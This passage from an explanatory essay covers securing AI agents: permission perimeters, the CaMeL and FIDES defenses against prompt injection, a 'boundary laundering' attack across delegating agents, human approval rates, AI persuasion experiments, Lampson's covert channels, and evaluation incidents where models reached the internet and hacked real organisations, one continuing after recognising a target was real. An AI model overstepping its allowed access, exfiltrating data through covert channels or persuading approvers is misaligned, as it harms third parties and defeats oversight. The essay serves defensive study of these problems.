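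One disputed case is a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in December 2025, which the Financial Times reported early in 2026, citing four unnamed people. As GeekWire and The Standard relay the story, engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes, and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called this and a second outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

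Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems. It also said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

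The two accounts of the December event conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon's post denies that AI was the cause, but not that Kiro made the change. If a misconfigured role allowed the change, the permission system correctly enforced a role that was too broad.

None of these reports mentions a verified perimeter, but a proof of correct enforcement would not have prevented either incident, because by these accounts both systems correctly enforced the permissions people had set.

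### Separating the plan from the data

Training makes prompt injection less likely to succeed. In one test that Anthropic cites, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5–6% of the time. Anyone who wants a guarantee therefore needs a defense outside the model. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk relate Hardy's problem to *information-flow integrity*, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted results. The strongest defenses for agents apply this principle by tracking where each piece of data came from and where it may go.

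CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is the best-known of them. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025, building on a design by the programmer Simon Willison that uses two models. The *privileged* model sees Ana's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the contents of her emails. The *quarantined* model reads the emails but has no tools. Suppose Ana asks for a summary of her project emails to go to Ben. The privileged model writes a short program:

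```
emails  = read_emails("project")
summary = quarantined("Summarize these emails", emails)
send_email(to="Ben", body=summary)
```

Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program. If an email says "send me the tax file", the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can only return text. The program has no step that reads the tax file, and nothing in an email can add one. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this *control-flow integrity*, meaning that the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on trusted information.

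A fixed plan does not protect the data that passes through it. Suppose Ana asks the agent to send the summary to "the address in Ben's latest email", and a stranger has sent a message that looks like Ben's. The agent follows the same plan but sends the summary to the stranger. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system based on CaMeL, calls these two tags *sources* and *readers*. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy, which could block sending private data to an address taken from an unverified email.

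### Labels that combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, work out the rules for such tags and apply them in FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Each value has a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps only the readers they have in common. If Ana and her accountant may read the tax file, and Ana, Ben and the accountant may read the project notes, then a text made from both has the label

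{Ana, accountant} ∩ {Ana, Ben, accountant} = {Ana, accountant}.

The agent may send a text only if every recipient is one of the text's permitted readers, so it cannot send this one to Ben. Each value also has an integrity label, *trusted* or *untrusted*, and anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A second rule allows a *consequential* action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to it.

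In an ordinary agent, these rules soon block almost everything, because once the model reads one untrusted email, the whole conversation becomes untrusted and the agent can no longer take any consequential action. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation. It stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.

Sometimes the planner has to know what a text contains. Suppose Ana asks the agent to check her emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to her calendar. FIDES can handle this as follows:

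1. The planner fetches the emails, and FIDES hides their text in variables.
2. A quarantined model reads them and answers only "yes" or "no" to whether they contain a meeting request.
3. The planner looks at that answer.
4. If it is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the date, time and names into another variable.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable.

The answer in step 2 comes from untrusted text, so the strict rule would block step 5. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser policy that accepts such an answer, because one bit of information is too little to carry an instruction. A malicious email could still create a false appointment or hide a real one, but it could not make the planner send out the tax file.

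### The price in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of prompt injections. They compared FIDES with a basic agent that kept everything in one conversation, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for both. This table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, with a simple average in the last column.

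| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic agent, rules enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Without rules, 152 injections succeeded against the basic agent. With rules, none succeeded against either agent.

That zero excludes three attacks on FIDES that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successful but the researchers removed after inspection. Across all the agents they tested, they discounted attacks that the rules blocked before they took effect, attacks that used actions the policy allowed, such as sending a Slack message without a link, and attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's actions. This is fair if the question is whether the rules held, but it means the zero does not count harm done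 through permitted actions.

The lost tasks failed for two main reasons. GPT-4o sometimes confused variables or made needless tool calls, and a better model helps with that. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1. Other tasks failed because the rules forbade them, and a stronger model cannot complete those without looser rules. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker tries to make it do through prompt injection.

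In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with models newer than GPT-4o and o1, in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the agent had to write its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step if the first result shows that one is needed, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps already in its plan.

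*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on the original AgentDojo as "comparable" to that of an unprotected agent. The later tests used several agents and a different benchmark, so both results may be right, but Ana should not assume that the protection leaves task performance unchanged.

To test security, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks per model and setup. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, but the benefit varied by model. The success rate against the older GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. CaMeL therefore added nothing measurable to one of the best models on these attacks, and its value for a strong model lies in stopping attacks that no benchmark contains. The researchers warn against reading GPT-5.5's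 result as immunity, because the benchmark does not include attackers who adapt, and a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model it tested.

This evaluation ran CaMeL without any policies on data, because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. The figures therefore measure only how well CaMeL protects the plan.

### Secure agents in an insecure system

The attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the way agents pass work to one another. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applications. One agent fetched the applications from a database, another sent messages, and all three ran CaMeL. Someone had planted an instruction in the database, which the coordinator and the database agent correctly treated as data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request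 to the messaging agent, which treats whatever the coordinator writes as its user's instructions. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore read the planted text as a trusted command, and the agent also sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, and they prove that it is hard to avoid. They consider agents arranged in a tree, where each can call those below it, and assume that an agent can use the result of one call in the text of the next. If there are at least two agents and some tool returns untrusted data, then the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it. The agent with that tool has either another agent below it or one above it:

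- If there is one below, the agent can call the tool and then put the result into an instruction to the agent below.
- If there is one above, that agent can ask for the tool's result and then put it into its next instruction to the same agent.

Either way, untrusted data ends up in an instruction.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives every request between agents separate parts for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against this version, but the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

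The guarantee assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency, but the current interpreter does not. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a request for help. If the email contains no such request, `urgent` stays "no" and may keep its trusted label, even though its value now depends on the email. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw from CaMeL.

FIDES has a related limit. It restricts direct flows of data, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something secret. Costa and colleagues accepted this limit because, they argue, full noninterference would in practice forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

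### An honest plan and a dishonest customer

Ana could rebuild her refund agent with these tools. The privileged model would write a plan in which a quarantined model reads the customer's letter and answers whether it reports a broken item. The plan would have the agent pay the refund if the answer is "yes".

A customer whose lamp is undamaged writes, "My lamp arrived broken." The letter contains no hidden instruction. The quarantined model reads it correctly, the plan follows one of its two intended branches, and the refund goes to the person who placed the order. Peters-Gill and colleagues call it *branch steering* when untrusted data determines which branch a plan takes, and their definition of security permits it.

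FIDES's strict rule would stop this payment because untrusted text led to it, but it would also stop every honest refund that depends on a customer's word. If Ana chooses the looser policy and accepts a yes-or-no answer, each letter contributes only one bit. That bit can still get the letter's writer up to $499, and forty letters can draw up to $19,960. Restricting how much information strangers can supply makes it hard for them to give the agent orders, but it doesn't limit how much money a single answer can release.

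Attackers can also do harm through text alone. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Ben would then receive a permitted message from the right sender, but might make a decision without the warning the summary should have contained.

The planner can also choose badly. Costa and colleagues treat the model as trusted, though they acknowledge that it makes mistakes. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious payment. It saw a large amount, judged the payment suspicious, and changed the password without reading the payment's description. Because it had looked only at trusted data, the rules allowed the change. The benchmark counted this as a success, but the rules would also have allowed the change if the payment had been the user's rent. Similarly, a planner that issued forty bad refunds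 because it had misunderstood Ana's request would satisfy the integrity rule, since her request is trusted.

*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, so that a program can be checked before it runs. This could allow rules about sequences of actions, such as "never pay before checking the order". Someone would still have to define "owed the money" in terms of events the system can observe.

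### Would narrower permissions be enough?

Security engineers usually reply that an agent should have only the permissions it needs for its task, a principle they call *least privilege*. After the PocketOS deletion, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that each agent needs its own account with "its own least privileged entitlements".

The reply is right about that incident. The task didn't require deleting the live database, so a token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion without hindering the task. The same probably applies to the role at Amazon. An agent that only has to draft reports doesn't need permission to delete them, and Anthropic lets Cowork users and administrators choose whether the agent may only read a folder, may also write to it, or may write but not delete.

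Someone still has to choose the permissions, though. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had narrower tokens but did not make clear which to pick, so the easiest choice gave the agent too much access. Hardy saw a similar problem at Tymshare, where each new permission created security holes in programs that had been secure and each new restriction broke legitimate programs, until the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

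Narrow permissions also limit how useful an agent can be. Anthropic's chat product runs code in a temporary container with no access to the user's files. Anthropic says this keeps the possible damage very small but also limits what Claude can do there. Inside the company, Claude now routinely gets enough access to take down an internal service because developers get more done that way. Anthropic would have rejected that level of access a year earlier. In the FIDES results, enforcing the rules on a basic agent reduced the share of banking tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5%. Those rules restricted information rather than permissions, so the figure is only indirect evidence of how much least privilege limits an agent.

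The daily cap on refunds can also delay legitimate ones. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a lamp and thirty of Ana's customers are each owed $300, or $9,000 in total. The agent can pay sixteen of them, for $4,800, before the next refund would exceed the cap. The other fourteen have to wait. Ana could lower the limit for a single refund to $50, which would reduce the most she can lose to one false claim by 90%, but then a person would have to handle every honest claim above $50. With a limit of zero, she would lose nothing to fraud, but the agent couldn't issue any refunds.

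So narrower permissions work well when the job does not require the harmful action, but they work poorly for refunds. Paying an honest customer and paying a liar are the same action, so Ana cannot forbid one without forbidding the other.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway began delaying deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, and users can cancel them during that time. An agent can still delete things, but a mistake does much less damage if someone notices it in time. Ana could hold refunds for two days in the same way. A delay would not have helped the Cowork user, because nobody can take back a file that an attacker has already copied.

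## What happens when effects pass through people or unmodeled connections?

A two-day hold on refunds helps only if someone looks at them before the money leaves. Ana might therefore have the gateway pay only refunds that she has approved. The gateway can enforce this without judging what any letter means, because her approval is one more recorded fact. Someone could then prove that every refund the agent pays is one she approved:

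Paid ⊆ Approved.

Ana's requirement is different. She wants every refund that the agent pays to be one that the shop owes:

Paid ⊆ Owed.

This follows from the theorem only with another piece of domain knowledge, Approved ⊆ Owed, the assumption that Ana never approves a refund the shop doesn't owe. If she clicks "yes" every time, the theorem guarantees only that the agent pays no refund it did not request.

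People can also affect outcomes when no rule mentions them. A perimeter model treats a message on Ana's screen as a permitted event but doesn't cover what she does after reading it. She may change the policy, type in a password or phone her bank, and none of these actions passes through the modeled interface.

### What people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, at first asked its user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. By August the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

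A perfect reviewer would approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. How often people catch dangerous requests is more informative, and Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts.

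Anthropic also gave the commands to *auto mode*, in which an AI classifier reviews each action instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%, a gain of about half a percentage point.

Anthropic was comparing two modes of its own product, and the testers were not risking their own work. Data from real use shows a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But this was not a randomized comparison, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

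In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had created a standing rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules in practice allowed any command. A user with a rule that broad is no longer asked about shell commands, but "the agent runs no command without approval" remains true because one approval covers every future command.

People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, but only 3% of individual prompts. That is a reason to ask Ana fewer, bigger questions, although a programmer may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

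If Ana hands the approvals to a classifier, the theorem keeps the same form, and the agent does only what the classifier accepts. In this experiment, the classifier accepted 11% of the dangerous commands. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, so the sessions with the most blocks return to human review, which did worse than the classifier.

### Watching instead of approving

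Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence about human oversight. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, and argues that people can oversee an agent without approving every action if they can step in when it matters. The Decoder is more skeptical in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

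The reasons for interrupting slightly support the second reading, because few of the common ones have much to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or found Claude slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

An interruption also comes after the agent has started to act. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is little time for someone to notice a mistake, understand it and stop it. This delay may not matter for most actions, because the user can undo them. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the almost one million tool calls it sampled from its customers' agents were irreversible. That is still about 8,000 calls, and the estimate relies on Claude's own classifications.

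### When the user passes on the attack

Even an attentive user can give an agent a harmful instruction without knowing it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee what looked like a colleague's request for help, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

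We can't estimate from one employee how often people fall for such requests, but in the 24 runs the model's own judgment helped little once someone had. CaMeL and FIDES would also have had trouble, because they treat the user's request as trusted, and so would a classifier that checks whether an action matches that request.

Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped this attack, with a network rule that blocks the transfer no matter who requests it and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach. Both are boundary properties, so a verified perimeter could enforce them. But the perimeter must not let the user approve exceptions, or the attacker will ask the user for one.

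### Persuasion through permitted messages

An agent might also talk its user into something. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reports four experiments on how persuasive current models are, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

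The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points. The human persuaders did less well:

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent another eight hours practicing against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

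In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving. This fading does little to make approvals safer, because an agent only has to persuade Ana until she clicks "yes", though it may be reassuring about political campaigns.

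The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers about matters that cost them at most £1, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. None of the participants was in charge of a permission system. The study is therefore evidence of what a model could do through permitted messages, but it doesn't show that agents manipulate their users. Hackenburg and colleagues do list AI systems influencing the people who audit them as one of the dangers.

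One of their results suggests a partial defense. When they limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one, it lost its persuasive advantage over the coached debaters. Factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, conversations with more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. A perimeter can limit the length and speed of messages without evaluating their content. Even with these limits, though, the AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater.

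### Effects that arrive later

An agent's output can also do harm long after it leaves the perimeter. Suppose Ana's agent writes a script to tidy the shop's order records and saves it in a shared folder. The perimeter checks the write against the safety rule and logs it as permitted. On Monday, Ben runs the script on his own laptop, with his own permissions, and it deletes the records. The proof doesn't cover the deletion, because it happens later, on a computer that the model doesn't include. Documents and advice can have delayed effects too. If the agent recommends a bad supplier, the harm begins when Ana signs the contract.

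Some files can take effect before anyone decides to use them. Up to January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws in Claude Code that let settings in a downloaded project take effect before the program asked whether the user trusted the folder. The next program that opens a folder may therefore execute a file that the perimeter treats only as data.

A stranger's instruction can also get into the notes an agent keeps between sessions, and the agent then reads it again every time it starts. An online tool that Ana approved in March may behave differently in June, because its owner can change it without asking her.

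After the February exercise, someone posted the successful prompt in Anthropic's internal chat so that colleagues could discuss it. Another employee pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Nobody had planned this route from a discussion of an attack to agents that might carry it out. Staff then added distinctive text to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

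### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could give private data to someone else's program and be sure that the program would not pass it on. The customer can see wrong results if the program does its job badly, but will usually see no sign of a leak.

Lampson listed ways for the data to get out. The program could save it in a file for its owner to collect later, or hold it until the owner next runs the program. It could hide the data in something it has to send anyway, such as its bill. It could also vary its load on the computer so that another program can detect the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind a *covert channel* because it isn't meant to carry information. It resembles the side channels that worry AWS, except that the sender leaks the data on purpose.

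The bill shows how little room a leak needs. Suppose a tax program may charge Ana any amount from $10.00 to $20.23. That gives 1,024 possible bills, which can carry

log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

This is enough to report her income to the nearest thousand dollars, up to $1,023,000. A bill of $10.84 could mean an income of $84,000. Lampson's remedy, *masking*, lets the customer determine the bill from the seller's published prices. The program can refuse the job but can't choose the amount.

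Covert channels are harder to close, and making them unreliable does not close them. Suppose an observer who times the computer guesses each bit correctly only 51% of the time. According to information theory, the channel can carry about one reliable bit for every 3,500 guesses. At a hundred guesses a second, that is about 2,500 bits a day, enough for several hundred characters.

Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that files and bills could be made safe with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow the computer unreasonably. Lampson had already suggested the less demanding option of accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

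Lampson's other rules are hard to apply to AI agents. He required that a confined program keep no memory between runs and that any untrusted program it calls also be confined. Many agents remember earlier sessions, and nobody can confine Ana after she has read an agent's reply. Masking the reply would require Ana to decide its contents in advance, so she would have little reason to ask the agent.

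To block every channel, one must first list them all, and Lampson wrote that "there is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in even a moderately complex system. A person can go through every channel in a model, but people build models from what they know about a system, and a covert channel is something its designers never thought of as a channel. Lampson's own list contained only the leaks he knew about. Two of the subtlest examples came from a colleague, A. G. Fraser, and someone else might have added another. Even a complete list can go out of date when somebody connects a new tool or lets another agent read the company chat.

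### Test environments with an open connection

An unmodeled connection can be much more ordinary than the subtle channels Lampson worried about. In 2026, several AI companies missed an internet connection in environments that should have been sealed off, where they test how well their models can break into computers by giving them fictional targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations, three in total.

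The environment belonged to Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic believed the environment had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest incident was in April, and neither company knew about the connection until the review in July. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

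Google had a similar incident with the same testing partner, Irregular. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google confirmed its Gemini model accessed three companies' systems during a test in May, and that Irregular said the internet connection was unintentional. Mariella Moon's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (2026) also attributes the incident to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. Eastern Eye mentions a similar incident involving a Meta model.

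A proof that Irregular's software kept every modeled action inside the fictional network would have relied on the false assumption that the environment had no connection to the internet. By Anthropic's account, Claude used an open path and did not have to break any barrier. In July, by contrast, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A proof that covered the flawed code might have prevented that escape, but a proof about code cannot close a connection that its authors believe does not exist.

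The false assumption also affected the models' behavior. Anthropic's instructions said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, so it took the real systems for part of the exercise. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, continued even after it recognized that a target was real. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then convinced itself otherwise. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Google says Gemini did the same in all three of its cases. Anthropic cautions that a few uncontrolled incidents can't establish that newer models behave better.

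One of Anthropic's incidents also had a delayed effect. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public collection, where it stayed for about an hour. In that time, fifteen real systems installed and ran it, including one at a security company that the model had never targeted.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate on misconfigured machines may have been higher, since some runs may not have used one. Even so, someone could have watched many uneventful tests without learning that the connection was open. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet paths before the tests began would have helped to reveal it.

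## Can the model be widened to cover the outside world?

A perimeter's model leaves out the customer who lies, the user who clicks "yes" and the internet connection that nobody knew about. If the model were widened to include Ana's customers, Ben's laptop and the network around a test environment, a proof could also cover what happens there.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), proposed systems with three parts:

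- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states in the model's terms which outcomes are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, a probability bound or a comparable assurance that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

Ana's world model might describe how often customers lie about broken lamps. Her specification could then be "the chance of losing more than $1,000 a month to false claims is below one in a thousand". Containment verification cannot express that requirement because it covers only events at the boundary.

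The guarantee is, by definition, relative to the world model. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the domain knowledge K becomes part of the model, so the verifier can prove the requirement R itself, though someone still has to check K. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimates those effects, not for a complete model of the world.

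Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro went further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), calling proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot make a false theorem true. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could let a powerful, untrusted AI write both a program and its proof, and run the program only if a small trusted checker accepts the proof. One of their examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make dangerous pathogens.

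The argument about theorems is right, provided the checker has no flaw like the one in Lean's kernel. But the value of a theorem about a synthesizer depends on how well the model describes both the machine and everything its products may touch.

### How model error weakens a bound

Let H be a harmful event, Q(H) its probability in the model and P(H) its true probability. The *total variation distance* d between the two distributions is the largest difference between them over all events E:

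d = max |P(E) − Q(E)|.

Since H is one of those events, its two probabilities differ by at most d, and so

P(H) ≤ Q(H) + d.

Suppose a verifier proves that the harm has a probability of at most one in a million in the model, and the model's error is at most one in a hundred. The guarantee about the world is then

P(H) ≤ 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001,

or about 1%. This is ten thousand times weaker than the proved figure. A better proof barely helps, since lowering the proved figure to one in a billion still leaves a bound of about 1%.

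The true risk may be far below the bound. If the model is wrong only about the weather, and the weather doesn't affect refunds, the error does no damage. But suppose the shop's order database is unavailable on one day in a hundred, the model leaves this out, and the agent pays every claim on those days. Then the harm happens on 1% of days, even though the model is right on the other 99%. Ana can't tell from d alone which case she is in.

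Errors also add up over time. If each step's prediction is off by at most 0.0001, whatever happened in earlier steps, the total error over a hundred steps can reach 0.01.

Tests can reduce the uncertainty, but small probabilities need a lot of them. Showing with 95% confidence that an event has a probability below p takes about 3/p independent trials in which it never happens, or 300 trials for one in a hundred and three million for one in a million. Those trials cover only one event, whereas d covers all events. If Ana could safely run three million realistic trials, she could measure the harm directly and would have less need for the model.

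### An agent that finds the model's mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the agent will meet the same mix of situations as in the tests, but its own choices can change that mix.

Suppose an agent has 100 possible actions. The model is exactly right about 99 of them, but it predicts that the last one is harmless when in fact it always does harm. Ana tests the model by trying every action equally often and finds an error of

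d = 1/100.

The agent then chooses the last action every time. The error is now d = 1, so the bound guarantees only that the probability of harm is at most 100%.

This choice may result from the model's mistake rather than chance. An agent that plans with the model looks for the action with the best predicted result, so a mistake that makes an action look better than it is also makes the agent more likely to choose it. The people represented in the model can also change their behavior. Ana's records show how customers behaved when her staff read their letters. Once people learn that a certain sentence always gets a refund, more of them will write it.

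In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe to use. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or carrying out an action, and they can persist when the system updates itself.

A guarantee therefore needs a bound on the error for everything the agent might do, including things nobody has tried. Physics sometimes provides one, because the equations of motion also hold for maneuvers no pilot has flown, but Ana has no comparable way to bound the error in a model of her customers.

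### Bodies, brains and other people's servers

Critics doubt that anyone can build adequate models of the dangers that matter most. Proving that a synthesizer never makes anything harmful would require predicting what a new virus does inside a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection lasts for days or weeks. Social effects are even harder to model, because whether a chatbot's answer misleads people depends on who repeats it and where. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it is shown out of context.

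A perfect model would also have to include the state of the world at the start. In 2024, scientists at Google published a map of about one millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes, and it still would not predict what the person will do.

The critics' third objection is that there are no precedents. Carmakers and drone makers would profit greatly from a proof that their products never hurt anyone, but none has one. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods on software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but the result concerned faults inside the software and did not guarantee that the spacecraft would land safely.

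This last objection seems the weakest of the three. Proofs may be rare only because they have taken so much work, and AI is reducing that work. The objection about complexity is more serious. Some proponents answer that physics already has complete laws for everything in ordinary life. That may be true, but nobody derives the behavior of a body or a shop from particle physics. Engineers use approximations that they have tested under particular conditions, and a proof based on such an approximation applies only under those conditions.

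### Worst cases and narrower questions

Proponents have a better reply, which is that a model doesn't have to predict what will happen. It can allow for everything that might. Let C be the event that the world stays within what the model allows. If the verifier proves that no allowed course of events leads to harm, then harm can happen only outside C:

P(H) ≤ P(not C).

Total variation is the wrong measure for a model like this, which differs from reality on purpose. Ana can use such a model today by assuming that every customer lies, so she doesn't have to estimate how many do. Her daily cap then limits the loss to $5,000 a day, and she can prove this without knowing how customers behave. But under the same assumption, an agent can avoid paying false claims only by paying no claims at all. Conservative models make it fairly easy to prove a limit on the size of a harm, but they are useless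 when the agent could meet the guarantee only by not doing its job.

Between a single estimate and the worst case lies a range. Suppose Ana is confident that at most 20% of claims are false, whatever the agent does. If it pays ten refunds a day of up to $499 each, she should expect to lose at most

10 × 0.2 × $499 = $998 a day.

This is a probabilistic guarantee of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues allow, and it depends on the 20%.

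Another reply is to prove something narrower, such as that a synthesizer refuses every order that matches a list of known pathogens. This is a boundary property, and proving it doesn't require simulating a body. But it gives no protection against a pathogen that is missing from the list. Much of the dispute about synthesizers arises because proponents are defending the narrow property while critics are attacking the broad one.

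Software has the same divide. Proving that Ana's program resists attacks mainly requires a model of her program, but proving that it never triggers an undiscovered bug in a stranger's server also requires a model of that server, including the bug.

Proponents also expect AI to help with the modeling. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model while building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyze. It cites early work in which researchers could measure the error that the simplification introduces. This is still a research proposal, and an error measured in environments the agent has explored could be larger in others. AI's help with proofs is further along, as the experiments on PocketFlow showed. An AI can also draft a model of Ana's customers in minutes, but checking the model still requires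 evidence of how those customers behave.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a program funded by the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

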